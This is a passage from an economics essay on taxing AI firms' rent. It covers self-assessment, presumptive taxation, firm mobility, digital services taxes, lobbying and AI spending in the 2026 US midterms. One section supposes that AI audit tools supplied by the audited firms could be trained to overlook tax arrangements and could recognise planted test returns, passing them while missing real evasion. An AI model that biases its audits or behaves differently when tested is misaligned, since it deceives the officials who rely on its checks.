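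Even a perfect token tax would fall on sales rather than rent. Suppose two firms each bill $10 billion. Including a normal return, one has costs of $9.8 billion and the other $4 billion. If neither can raise its prices, a 10% surcharge takes $1 billion from each. The first firm no longer earns a normal return, while the second keeps $5 billion of its $6 billion in rent. A token tax may still be a reasonable consumption tax, which is how Irwin and colleagues defend it.

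One way to value an asset for tax is self-assessment, in which the owner declares what the asset is worth, pays tax on that value, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, drew on Henry George and proposed a version for land in which the state was the buyer. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl extended the idea to most kinds of property in *Radical Markets* (2018).

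Suppose the asset is worth V to its owner, who declares P and pays a yearly tax at rate τ. If q(P) is the chance that a buyer appears at that price, the owner's expected gain for the year is

q(P)(P − V) − τP

An owner who lowers the declared price P by a dollar from its true value saves τ in tax and loses q in expected sale price, where q is the yearly chance that a willing buyer appears. The owner therefore declares honestly only if q equals τ, and declares too little if q is lower. At Altman's rate of 2.5%, an honest declaration would require a willing buyer to appear about once every forty years.

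This might have worked well for Facebook's Irish deal. Any rival that believed the IRS's valuation would have been eager to pay $6.3 billion for rights worth $19.9 billion, so Facebook would have had to choose its figure carefully. It would work less well for a whole AI firm worth a trillion dollars. Only rivals and governments could buy it. A rival would become a larger monopoly, and if the state itself bought the firm, it would be running an AI company. The seller could also keep a copy of the weights and the staff who know how to train the next model. Like Altman's levy, the tax would also fall on the normal return.

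A third approach is to presume that income is rent until the firm proves otherwise. *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (Vincent, 2026) applies this to the value that AI firms get from public data. The state would presume that a fixed share of a capable system's rent, perhaps 50%, came from material such as Wikipedia, public code and the traces people leave online. A firm with $10 billion of rent would start with a taxable base of $5 billion. If it could show that half of the data behind its model's abilities was licensed or fairly acquired, the base would fall to $2.5 billion.

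The evidence would include records of where the data came from and how much of each kind the firm used, along with experiments that remove or change some of the data to see which abilities depend on it. Independent auditors would review this evidence, and Vincent warns that the plan fails if the firms capture the auditors. The example takes a rent of $10 billion as known, so it addresses where the rent came from but not how large it is.

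A state could apply the same presumption to the amount. It would treat all receipts as rent except the costs and the required return to investors that the firm could document. Economic theory gives some reason to expect this to work. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed separately in 1981 that a seller who can prove its claims will reveal nearly everything if buyers assume the worst about anything it leaves out. If firms also had to pay before they appealed, delay would cost them money, and disputes like Microsoft's would probably move faster.

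The theory assumes that the evidence is easy to check, but only the firm can afford to retrain a large model without part of its data, and it would choose which experiments to show. The state would need fewer people to search for hidden income, but it would need highly skilled people to judge what the firm submitted. If they rejected too much of the firm's evidence, the tax would fall on normal returns and discourage investment.

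### When the audited firm supplies the auditor's tools

In an economy where AI does most of the work, tax officials would use AI to check this evidence, and the best tools might come from the firms they were auditing. A supplier that could read the auditors' questions would know what they suspected. It could also withdraw the service during a dispute or train the model to overlook certain arrangements. Even a small bias in the model could make hiding income profitable.

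Private auditing has a similar conflict of interest, because companies pay their own auditors. Deloitte has audited Microsoft since 1983, yet it flagged the transfer-pricing dispute in Microsoft's 2026 report as requiring a high degree of judgment. Professional rules and legal liability make this arrangement tolerable, and another accountant can repeat the work. With an AI tool, the second opinion might have to come from one of two or three rival AI firms, which pay the same tax and would benefit from the same blind spots.

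The tax office could test its tools by giving them invented tax returns with known errors, some in the style of the supplier's own accounts. This would catch crude bias, but a model that could distinguish the tests from real returns could pass them and still miss real cases. The office could also run openly available models on its own computers, which would keep its queries private and prevent anyone from cutting off its access. Those models might be weaker than the ones the firm's tax department used. If the gap became too wide, the state would have to train its own model.

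## Whether the firms or their profits can leave

A tax office that measures a firm's rent correctly can still fail to collect tax on it if the firm moves. Land doesn't have this problem, because a landowner who emigrates leaves the land behind and the next owner owes the same tax. The state doesn't have to watch its borders, negotiate with other governments or match their rates, which is much of the reason a land tax suits a small state.

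Some of an AI firm's assets are almost as hard to move as land. A data center is a building full of heavy equipment, with a grid connection that may have taken years to get. Customers mostly stay where they are too. The model itself is extremely easy to move. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a fast commercial line can copy to another country in about fifteen minutes. A firm can transfer its patents by filing paperwork, and it can move its headquarters without moving most of its staff. Researchers can emigrate, though many won't want to, and the firm can ship its chips abroad while they are still worth something.

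Wossnig (2026) argues in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that most of the rent comes from the assets that can move. Anyone can rent similar chips, so competition holds down the return on hardware, while the trained model and the brand earn the markup. A long shortage of electricity or chips would shift more of the rent to the owners of the sites and the hardware.

### Mobility and influence over policy

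In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), the political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that owners of mobile assets also get more say over policy. A ruler who wants revenue can ignore owners who cannot move or hide their property, but he has a reason to consult those who can, because a policy they dislike could shrink his tax base. The more readily the base shrinks, the closer his policies come to what the owners want. Bates and Lien used this to help explain why English kings, who wanted to tax movable goods as well as land, bargained with parliaments.

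In the bargaining model, the firm earns $1 trillion of rent and leaves if the tax goes above 49%. Suppose the state charges exactly 49% and then requires safety inspections that cost the firm $20 billion a year. The firm will leave unless the state cuts its tax by $20 billion, which lowers each citizen's dividend by about $59. A landowner paying the same 49% could not demand this cut, because the land can't be moved.

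Bates and Lien used this argument to explain how representative government grew. It is less encouraging where a few firms own the movable property and most citizens have nothing to withdraw.

### Leverage after the money is spent

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described the opposite tendency in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company digs a mine, it can go elsewhere, and nobody knows how much ore the site holds, so the host country offers generous terms. Once the mine is running and profitable, the company cannot move it and the terms look too generous, so the host asks for more and usually gets it.

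Suppose a mine costs $10 billion to build, brings in $3 billion a year in revenue and costs $1 billion a year to run. Investors want a 12% return, or $1.2 billion a year, so before construction the host government can ask for at most $800 million a year. Once the mine is built, the company will keep it open as long as it covers its running costs, so the government can ask for nearly $2 billion. The difference is the investors' normal return, so a government that takes it should not expect investors to build another mine there.

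Oil seems to fit the theory well. Before the Second World War, Middle Eastern governments generally received a fixed royalty on each ton. Venezuela passed a law in 1948 to secure half of the oil companies' profits, and Saudi Arabia agreed on the same split in 1950 with Aramco, the group of American companies that produced its oil. Aramco could agree readily because the US Treasury let it subtract the Saudi tax from its American tax. Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* (1991) puts Aramco's payments to Saudi Arabia at about $39 million in 1949 and $110 million in 1951, while its US tax fell from about $43 million to $6 million. Most of the Saudi gain therefore came from the companies' home state or from rising output.

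Iran tried to get more and failed. From 1945 to 1950 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company made about £250 million in profit and paid Iran about £90 million in royalties, by Yergin's figures. Iran nationalized the company in 1951 under Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh. The company withdrew its technicians and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and its competitors pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iranian output fell from over 600,000 barrels a day to about 20,000. In August 1953, a coup backed by American and British intelligence removed Mosaddegh. The following year a consortium of foreign companies returned and agreed to split the profits equally with Iran, roughly the terms Saudi Arabia had already obtained without nationalizing.

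Twenty years later, the same demand succeeded. By 1970, the United States had little spare oil capacity to make up for a boycott. Libya started with Occidental Petroleum, which had almost no other source of crude for its European customers, and cut the company's permitted output until it accepted higher taxes. The larger companies followed. Iraq nationalized its main producer in 1972, Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975, Venezuela nationalized its industry in 1976, and Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco in stages by 1980. Where foreign companies still held a share, several Gulf governments raised the royalty to 20% and the income tax to 85% in late 1974. If we ignore production costs, which were small, the two together took 88% of the official price of a barrel, up from half less than twenty-five years earlier.

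The wells could not be moved in either 1951 or 1973, so sunk investment alone cannot explain the difference. In 1951, Iran's customers could buy oil elsewhere, and Iran could not sell its oil without the companies' tankers and markets. A host country gains leverage when it holds something the company cannot replace quickly.

### Whether a data center is a good hostage

A new data center gives the state a hold over the firm that built it, as an oil field does, but a data center loses its value much faster. According to Wossnig, the most advanced chips become obsolete in two to three years and models in about eighteen months, while the building lasts fifteen to thirty years. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion buys chips that last three years and $4 billion buys a building and power equipment that last twenty. After three years without new chips, the state has a hold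 over only the building and power equipment, worth $3.4 billion, and a set of obsolete chips. A firm that expects higher taxes can send its next delivery of chips to another country without abandoning the data center.

The bargain therefore comes up for renegotiation every few years instead of becoming obsolete. A government that seized the site would still need foreign suppliers for new chips and models, so its position would be closer to Iran's in 1951 than to Libya's in 1970.

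Electricity is the main exception. If firms elsewhere had to wait years for a grid connection, a country that could supply a gigawatt immediately could charge for it, because firms could not easily replace that supply. The charge would be ordinary land rent of the kind George described. It might pay for a minimal state in a small country with plenty of power, but it would not capture the rent that firms earn on their models.

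### The home state, and California's billionaires

How far a state can use any of this depends on whether the firms are based there and how much they need its market. Many leading AI developers are based in the United States. The European Union is a large market that mostly imports their services, and many other countries are small markets that the firms could do without.

A home state has legal tools that hosts lack. The United States taxes the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries, though at a reduced rate. It also treats a company that merges with a foreign one as American if the old shareholders still own at least 80% of the merged company, so a firm can't change its nationality just by registering abroad. But the home state also has the most to lose if it drives a firm away. A host loses a service and the tax on it, while the home state can lose the firm's research staff,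 headquarters and next model.

California has the same exposure but lacks the legal tools, since its residents can move to Texas without a visa. In November 2026, its voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and some retirement assets. The tax would have applied to about 250 people (Dolan and Iyer, *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*), and a healthcare workers' union expected it to raise $100 billion. The vote was 52.8% to 47.2% in the count reported by Jefferson Public Radio (*California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). Billionaires spent $378 million against the measure (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026), and supporters raised $33.5 million.

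The tax made people leave before it was voted on. It would have covered anyone living in California on January 1, 2026, so a billionaire who wanted to be sure of avoiding it had to move ten months before the vote. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, moved out and gave $102 million to the opposition. A Stanford study reported by CBS News found that Brin, Larry Page, Peter Thiel and others who left had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. The study estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion.

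Departures account for less than half of that shortfall. If $540 billion is 30%, the total was about $1.8 trillion, and 5% of it would have been $90 billion. Without the people who left, 5% would have been $63 billion, which is $27 billion less. The other $33 billion has to come from something else, such as avoidance or lower valuations. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax and argued that venture funding in California had grown since the union proposed it. That is weak evidence, because an AI boom would have brought in money with or without the proposal.

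California's experience is better evidence about owners than about firms. Brin changed his own residence, and Google did not have to move with him. A tax on a company's rent raises the same amount wherever its shareholders live, so his departure would not have reduced the revenue. His move is a warning for plans that tax owners, and for any government that announces a tax on movable wealth a year in advance.

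California voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban. Italy instead plans a 26% tax on the unrealized gains on financial assets of wealthy people who leave the country. Minfin's *Нові податки для цифрових платформ і заможних резидентів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of new European taxes, puts the expected revenue at just over €13 million a year.

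### Taxing AI where people use it

A country that imports AI has little control over where the AI firm is based, but it can tax what its own residents buy. Wossnig's simulation tests how well such a tax works, using Britain as the example. It follows 2,000 households over 600 periods as machines take over nearly all work. A foreign firm supplies the AI and charges British businesses a license fee. The fee includes a rent of about 13% of national output, which leaves the country every year. Corporate tax collects almost none of this rent because the businesses deduct the fee as a cost.

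Two other taxes do better. A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in Britain raises 3.7% of output, and a 30% tax on the rent as it crosses the border raises about 3.9%. When Wossnig reduced the share of servers located in Britain from 100% to 20%, revenue from both taxes hardly changed. As Wossnig acknowledges, this follows from how the taxes are defined, because, like the token tax, they depend on where the customers are.

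The firm can also supply less AI as taxes reduce its rent. When Wossnig allowed for this, revenue was 5% to 25% lower, but it still rose with the rate up to 40%, the highest levy tested. National output, however, settled at about 78% of its untaxed level, a loss that would outweigh the revenue. Wossnig treats the size of the loss as illustrative, because the model compounds any lasting damage and needed a cap to keep the figures believable. Because of the cap, the simulation also cannot show whether a higher tax would eventually raise less money.

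The firm can also change where it books the rent by adjusting its transfer prices, a practice Norway's price board exists to prevent. With several taxes in force together, this shifting reduced revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Nayebi's basic income would cost about 11% of American GDP, so even 7.6% would fall well short of funding a comparable dividend.

The levy isn't purely a tax on rent, either. Raising 3.7% of output at a 10% rate requires a base of 37% of output, nearly three times the rent. Almost two thirds of the levy therefore falls on something else, including the normal return on chips. The border tax is closer to what a Georgist would want, but tax treaties usually limit such taxes to much less than 30%.

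The rent itself is an assumption. Wossnig based its size on studies of markups in other industries, and notes that the leading AI developers were still losing money in 2026. If freely available models caught up with the leading ones, competition would remove both the rent and the tax base. The simulation also assumes that the government can impose and collect the tax, that the foreign firm doesn't lobby or withdraw its service, and that the firm's home government doesn't retaliate.

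### Why Canada gave up its tax

Digital services taxes are the closest thing to Wossnig's levy that governments have tried. They usually take 2% or 3% of the revenue large technology companies earn from a country's users. American companies pay most of the tax, and the US government considers it discriminatory.

Canada passed a 3% digital services tax, with the first payments due on June 30, 2025. The night before, the government announced that it would not collect them, according to Western Standard's *Petition calls on Carney government to restore $3.7 billion Google tax*. Trade talks with the United States had broken down over the tax, and Prime Minister Mark Carney wanted to restart them. A White House fact sheet from that year gave the American position: "Only America should be allowed to tax American firms." This was nearly the opposite of US policy in 1950, when the Treasury let Saudi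 Arabia tax Aramco at the Treasury's expense.

Canada got little for dropping its digital services tax. It formally repealed the tax in a March 2026 budget law (BetaKit, *Feds reveal streams behind $1-billion VC initiative as budget becomes law*), but ended the trade talks in August without a deal. Karadeglija (2026) reported in September that Carney still refused to bring the tax back (*Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*).

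None of the companies had to leave Canada or threaten to. Under the bargaining model's rule for leaving, the tax should have worked, because a firm with healthy margins would not give up a whole market over 3% of its revenue there. The model does not include the firm's home government, which could threaten Canadian exporters who had nothing to do with the tax.

Other countries have held out against US tariff threats. In April 2026, Donald Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" over its digital tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June, he promised an immediate 100% tariff on any country with such a tax (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Britain, France, Italy and Austria still had digital taxes in July, and Poland and Belgium were preparing them (Rzeczpospolita, 2026, *Polska idzie śladem Francji i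 Wielkiej Brytanii*).

President Trump may now find it harder to impose tariffs quickly. The US Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, and the administration has been replacing them under a trade law that requires investigations. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes the latest proposals, with comments due in January 2027 and hearings after that. A tariff that takes months to impose gives the other side time to bargain, though it can still do great damage.

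The European Union is the largest test so far. In November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a 3% tax on big companies' revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and user data. InfoCom's *Διατλαντικές αντιδράσεις στον προτεινόμενο ψηφιακό φόρο της ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek report from early December, cites the European Commission's estimate that the tax would raise €5.9 billion a year, about €13 per person in the EU. The estimate leaves out AI companies, and the Commission was still considering whether to include them. Leaders were due to discuss the plan at a summit starting on December 17. The tax is part of a budget that every member state must approve, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, opposes it.

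Some of the tax might fall on the firms' customers. The European Publishers Council's *MFF and the EU Digital Services Tax Must Not Penalise European Publishers* (2026) warns that dominant platforms have passed earlier digital taxes on to their business customers. The publishers are lobbying for an exemption, but their point is fair. Any tax passed on to customers does not come out of the platform's rent.

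France is considering charging large companies €0.055 for each gigabyte they deliver to French users, Minfin reports. The charge would be tiny compared with a chatbot's revenue. A gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of text, which would bring in $1,250 at $5 per million tokens. Germany, the largest European market without a digital levy, has not decided what to do, according to Turki (2026) in *While Germany waits, big tech’s tax gap grows*.

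A small host country has less bargaining power than Canada or the EU because a firm can more easily stop serving it. Meta blocked news links in Canada in 2023 instead of paying publishers, and a market of five million people would be even easier to give up. If the country's businesses had come to depend on AI, suspending the service would hurt them immediately but reduce the firm's sales by only a fraction of a percent. Small countries often do better by offering low taxes and collecting a little on profits that firms earned elsewhere. Ireland has done this for decades, so it has good reason to oppose a tax that sends the money to the customers' countries.

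### The global minimum tax and its American exemption

Governments can also make leaving less rewarding. In 2021, more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed that multinationals with at least €750 million in revenue should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. If a subsidiary pays only 5% in a low-tax country, that country can raise the subsidiary's tax to 15%. If it doesn't, the parent company's government can collect the remaining 10 percentage points, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

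In the bargaining model, a minimum-tax treaty puts a floor under t′, the tax rate abroad. If foreign governments did not tax the firm, the home state could take up to 40% of the firm's rent before the firm would leave. With a 15% floor, it can take up to 49%, an extra $90 billion a year, or about $265 per citizen. A minimal state would get this money through the treaty without a larger tax office, although it would need enough diplomatic influence to keep other countries in the treaty.

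The United States never adopted the rules. In 2025, Congress drafted a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that imposed digital taxes or collected the minimum tax from American groups. The other members of the G7 then agreed to exempt groups with American parents, and Congress dropped the draft. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. A low-tax country may still charge American subsidiaries there the full 15%, but if it doesn't, other governments can no longer collect the difference. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets companies average their tax across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in the Caribbean.

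An AI firm that moved its headquarters out of the United States would lose the exemption, so the floor still gives it a reason to stay. The exemption helps firms more if they keep their headquarters in the United States and move only their profits. If a French company books profit in a low-tax country that leaves it untaxed, France can collect the 15%, so the company gains nothing by booking it there. An American company that does the same can keep much of the tax saving.

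## Lobbying and regulatory capture

A firm that can't leave the country or hide its income can still try to change the law. American firms got their exemption from the global minimum tax because Congress threatened other countries on their behalf. Firms could lobby over a rent tax too, because legislatures would set its rate and define rent.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of citizens

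In the bargaining model, a campaign to cut the tax is worth $10 billion a year to the firm, but no single citizen has enough at stake to fight it. This is true even if citizens could defeat the campaign for $100 million, a hundredth of what they would save together.

Olson's earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explains when a group overcomes this problem. A member who receives a share F of the group's gain V will pay the whole cost C alone if

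F × V > C

A citizen's share of the group's gain, F, is one in 340 million. If three firms split the rent equally, F is a third, and each firm stands to gain $3.3 billion from a lower tax. Any one of them would pay for a $100 million campaign even if the other two paid nothing. If 10,000 firms split the same rent, each would gain only $1 million, and like the citizens, none would gain enough to pay for the campaign alone. An industry therefore gains political power when it becomes more concentrated, even if its total wealth stays the same.

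Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson pointed out that American farm organizations offered members-only services such as insurance and paid for lobbying out of the dues. An association of dividend recipients could do the same. People also vote and volunteer out of duty or anger, which Olson's theory explains badly. An ambitious politician may also take up a cause that nobody has organized.

### How an industry acquires its regulator

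Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the industry it is meant to regulate or tax. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation normally works this way. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in return for subsidies, price controls or limits on competition. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, since subsidies would attract newcomers who would share them. His examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

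An AI firm with $1 trillion of rent might similarly welcome a $2 billion safety license, because it could easily afford the license and a small rival could not. The license would also protect the rent that the state taxes, so the tax office would have little reason to object.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) argues that an industry wins less than Stigler had claimed, because a politician who gives it everything loses too many voters. Suppose each ten-point cut in the rent tax brings a politician campaign money worth 2% of the vote. The first cut loses 1%, because few people notice it, and the second loses 3%, because the dividend is now visibly smaller. The politician makes the first cut and refuses the second, so a 49% tax falls to 39%. On Peltzman's account, a dividend state would lose part of its revenue to lobbying and keep the rest, as long as voters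 notice the losses.

Luigi Zingales was less reassuring in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). He described a "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family, in which money buys political power, which then protects and increases the money. A ten-point tax cut would give the model's firm another $100 billion a year, more than six times the roughly $15 billion that all sides spent on the 2024 US federal elections. Peltzman's voters limit what the firm can take only if they hear about it, and a firm that rich could buy newspapers or fund the research that journalists rely on. Zingales thought the strength of the circle depended on the media, independent prosecutors, campaign-finance law and how concentrated the economy was.

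### The case for having less to sell

Libertarians have a good reply, which is that firms lobby because the state has favors to sell. Limits on campaign money leave those favors in place, so firms find other ways to pay for them. A minimal state has no subsidies, tariffs or production licenses to hand out. Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline routes after 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984, so airlines can no longer lobby it to keep rivals off a route.

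Officials with wide powers can also extract money from firms. Fred McChesney, a legal scholar, argued in 1987 that politicians threaten an industry with costly rules and then accept contributions for dropping them. If this is common, much of what looks like bribery is closer to extortion, and a state without the power to make such rules couldn't extort firms this way. George expected his land tax to reduce corruption too, since land is in plain view and it is hard for an owner and an official to collude to misstate its value.

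Evidence that a smaller state is less corrupt is mixed. Edward Glaeser and Raven Saks's *Corruption in America* (2006) compared convictions of public officials across American states and found no correlation between corruption and the size of government. But no American state is close to minimal, so the data can't show what would happen if a government had almost no favors to grant.

A single tax also concentrates lobbying on the favors that remain. A one-point cut in a tax on $1 trillion of rent is worth $10 billion a year, more than twice what all interests reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024. In today's system, firms often lobby against each other. In 2017, House Republicans proposed a tax change that would have favored exporters over importers. Exporters such as Boeing supported it, retailers such as Walmart fought it, and House Republicans dropped it. But under a rent tax,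 every firm that pays wants a lower rate, and no other industry has to make up the difference, because the lost revenue comes out of the dividend.

AI firms may find it easier to change the definition of rent than the tax rate. Suppose they have invested $1 trillion and the law exempts a 12% return on that investment. Raising the exemption to 13% removes $10 billion a year from the tax base, which saves the firms $4.9 billion and costs each citizen about $14. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best on technical questions that voters ignore, and the size of the exemption is a highly technical question.

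Australia tried to introduce a rent tax on a concentrated industry in 2010. Kevin Rudd's government announced a 40% tax on mining profits above a normal return, defined as the interest rate on government bonds. Mining companies spent about A$22 million on a campaign against the tax. In June, Rudd's party replaced him, partly for other reasons, and his successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a new tax with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata.

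The revised tax applied only to coal and iron ore, at a rate of 30% that a special allowance reduced to 22.5%. Companies could earn seven percentage points more than the bond rate before they paid the tax, and could deduct the market value of mines they already had. According to Treasury estimates released in 2011, these changes would cost about A$60 billion over ten years. The government expected about A$3 billion in the first year but collected about A$200 million, partly because ore prices had fallen. Parliament repealed the tax in 2014.

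The mining companies therefore won on both the rate and the definition, and the definition probably mattered more to the revenue. Their success suggests that relief from a rent tax is a favor worth lobbying for, but Australia wasn't a minimal state, so its experience doesn't refute the libertarian reply in general. Governments don't always lose, since Norway has kept its 78% rate since 1992 with an equally concentrated industry. A dividend might help to defend the tax, because people would notice a smaller payment more easily than a change in public revenue, although the oil companies' campaigns in Alaska cast some doubt on this.

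### If lobbying pays so well, why is there so little of it?

In 2004, Congress let American companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of up to 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) identified 93 companies that had lobbied for this tax break. They spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, about $220 for each dollar spent.

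This return is probably overstated. The calculation credits lobbying with the entire law, which might have passed anyway. It also assumes that the companies would otherwise have paid the normal rate, though many would have left the money abroad and paid nothing for years. But if the saving is right, raising the chance of passage by less than half a percentage point was enough to recover the $283 million the companies spent on lobbying.

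Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy legislation supports this explanation. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether Congress enacted a policy, yet returned more than 130% on average because the policies were worth so much. The bargaining model's formula for a campaign's value, qΔR, gives the same result when q is very small and R is very large.

Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice economics, asked in 1972 why firms spend so little on politics if political favors are so valuable. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, took up his question. Around 2000, defense companies and their employees gave well under $20 million in an election cycle, while the government spent about $134 billion a year on defense procurement. If contributions bought contracts, the companies should have given far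 more.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) concluded that most campaign money comes from individuals who enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might enjoy giving to a museum. It also reviewed about forty studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' votes depended mainly on their party, their own beliefs and their constituents' preferences.

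AI companies' lobbying budgets are small too. In 2025, Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. Meta's research tax credits for that year were worth about 150 times its lobbying budget, although Congress had created the credit long before. The lobbying figures exclude advertising, grants to think tanks and election spending.

The small totals and the high returns are compatible if the first few million dollars produce most of the benefit. A firm needs enough lobbyists to meet the right legislators and draft the right clause, and a second hundred add little. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) described lobbying as a subsidy to sympathetic legislators, who lack the staff to do the legislative work themselves. This would be a problem for a minimal state with a small legislature, because it would depend on the firms' own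 experts to explain what their rent is.

Firms may also gain influence from money they never spend. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) argued that an interest group can influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent. If the politician gives in, the group keeps its money and no contribution appears in the records. Free riding also holds spending down, because a firm that pays to lobby for a tax cut shares the benefit with its competitors. If one firm earned all the rent, it would not face this restraint.

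### What AI money won in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 are the first large test of AI money in politics. Most of the money has come through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light regulation under a single national law. Public First, backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports stronger safeguards. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, both groups accept some guardrails and differ most over whether federal law should override state laws.

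Published totals vary because they count different spending. NDTV Profit gives more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, or about $117 million together. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million, but only for House and Senate races. The difference probably includes spending on state races, such as the election for governor of Florida, and costs that federal filings don't assign to a candidate. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, which includes spending by the crypto industry, whose main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

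Reports also differ on how much money Leading the Future has raised. The group claimed more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure appears to include pledges. In June, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the amount raised at just over $75 million. Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested.

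NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, with two of its races still undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate may not reflect its influence. If 36 of the 48 were certain to win and the other 12 had even odds, 42 would win on average without any help. Sledge (2026) calculated late in the campaign, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

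The networks had concentrated on the primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. A primary can also decide who represents a safe district. In Texas, a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. In *Election results*, White counted 88 seats where AI or crypto groups had spent money in the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but donors prefer likely winners, so this number doesn't show how many races the money changed.

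The most expensive contest was the June primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, lost even though Public First spent about $15 million for him, nearly twice the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who doubted that Leading the Future had caused Bores's defeat. The same article describes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who resisted White House pressure to drop an AI bill, attacked AI money in his campaign and won.

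Even so, a state legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, whatever decided the election. But the campaign against Bores also mobilized the other side and was part of the reason Leading the Future lost its second Brockman donation.

Candidates backed by AI money did badly in November's close races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future and a related group spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans the network supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

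The morning after the election, White counted nine losses for AI and crypto groups in the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. Most of that was probably crypto money, since the crypto industry spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio alone. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to a broader cause: the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The main Republican Senate super PAC spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races. AI groups that backed Republicans would have done badly in any case.

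Voters also disliked the industry. Two thirds told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how opposition to data centers influenced important races. By Stan's count, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Olson's theory can explain this, because a data center brings noise and higher electricity bills to a small group of neighbors, who then have a strong reason to organize. A change to the definition of rent would cost everyone a few dollars, so no particular group would have a strong reason to organize against it.

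The midterms are therefore only modest evidence about a rent tax. AI companies and their founders funded both sides of a dispute over regulation, but they might not divide the same way over a tax that takes half their rent. Some have supported smaller taxes. In 2025, for example, Amodei suggested a levy of about 3% of AI revenue. California's billionaire tax may be a closer comparison. Its opponents outspent its supporters by about eleven to one and won by less than six points.

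All the AI money spent on the midterms came to only about 1% of what a one-percentage-point tax cut would be worth each year to the firm in the model. Voters defeated a $117 million effort in which much of the money was spent on opposing sides. Nobody knows whether they could defeat $10 billion spent on one side.

Even a weak lobby can usually block a law more easily than it can pass one. A bill needs both houses of Congress, the president's approval and usually 60 votes in the Senate. These requirements would protect a rent tax once it was law, because a bill to cut it would have to meet them too. But AI firms change their products and contracts constantly, so a definition of taxable rent written for this year's business may miss most of the rent in five years. The firms could then lower their tax just by blocking updates to the law.

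### When the state takes up the firms' cause

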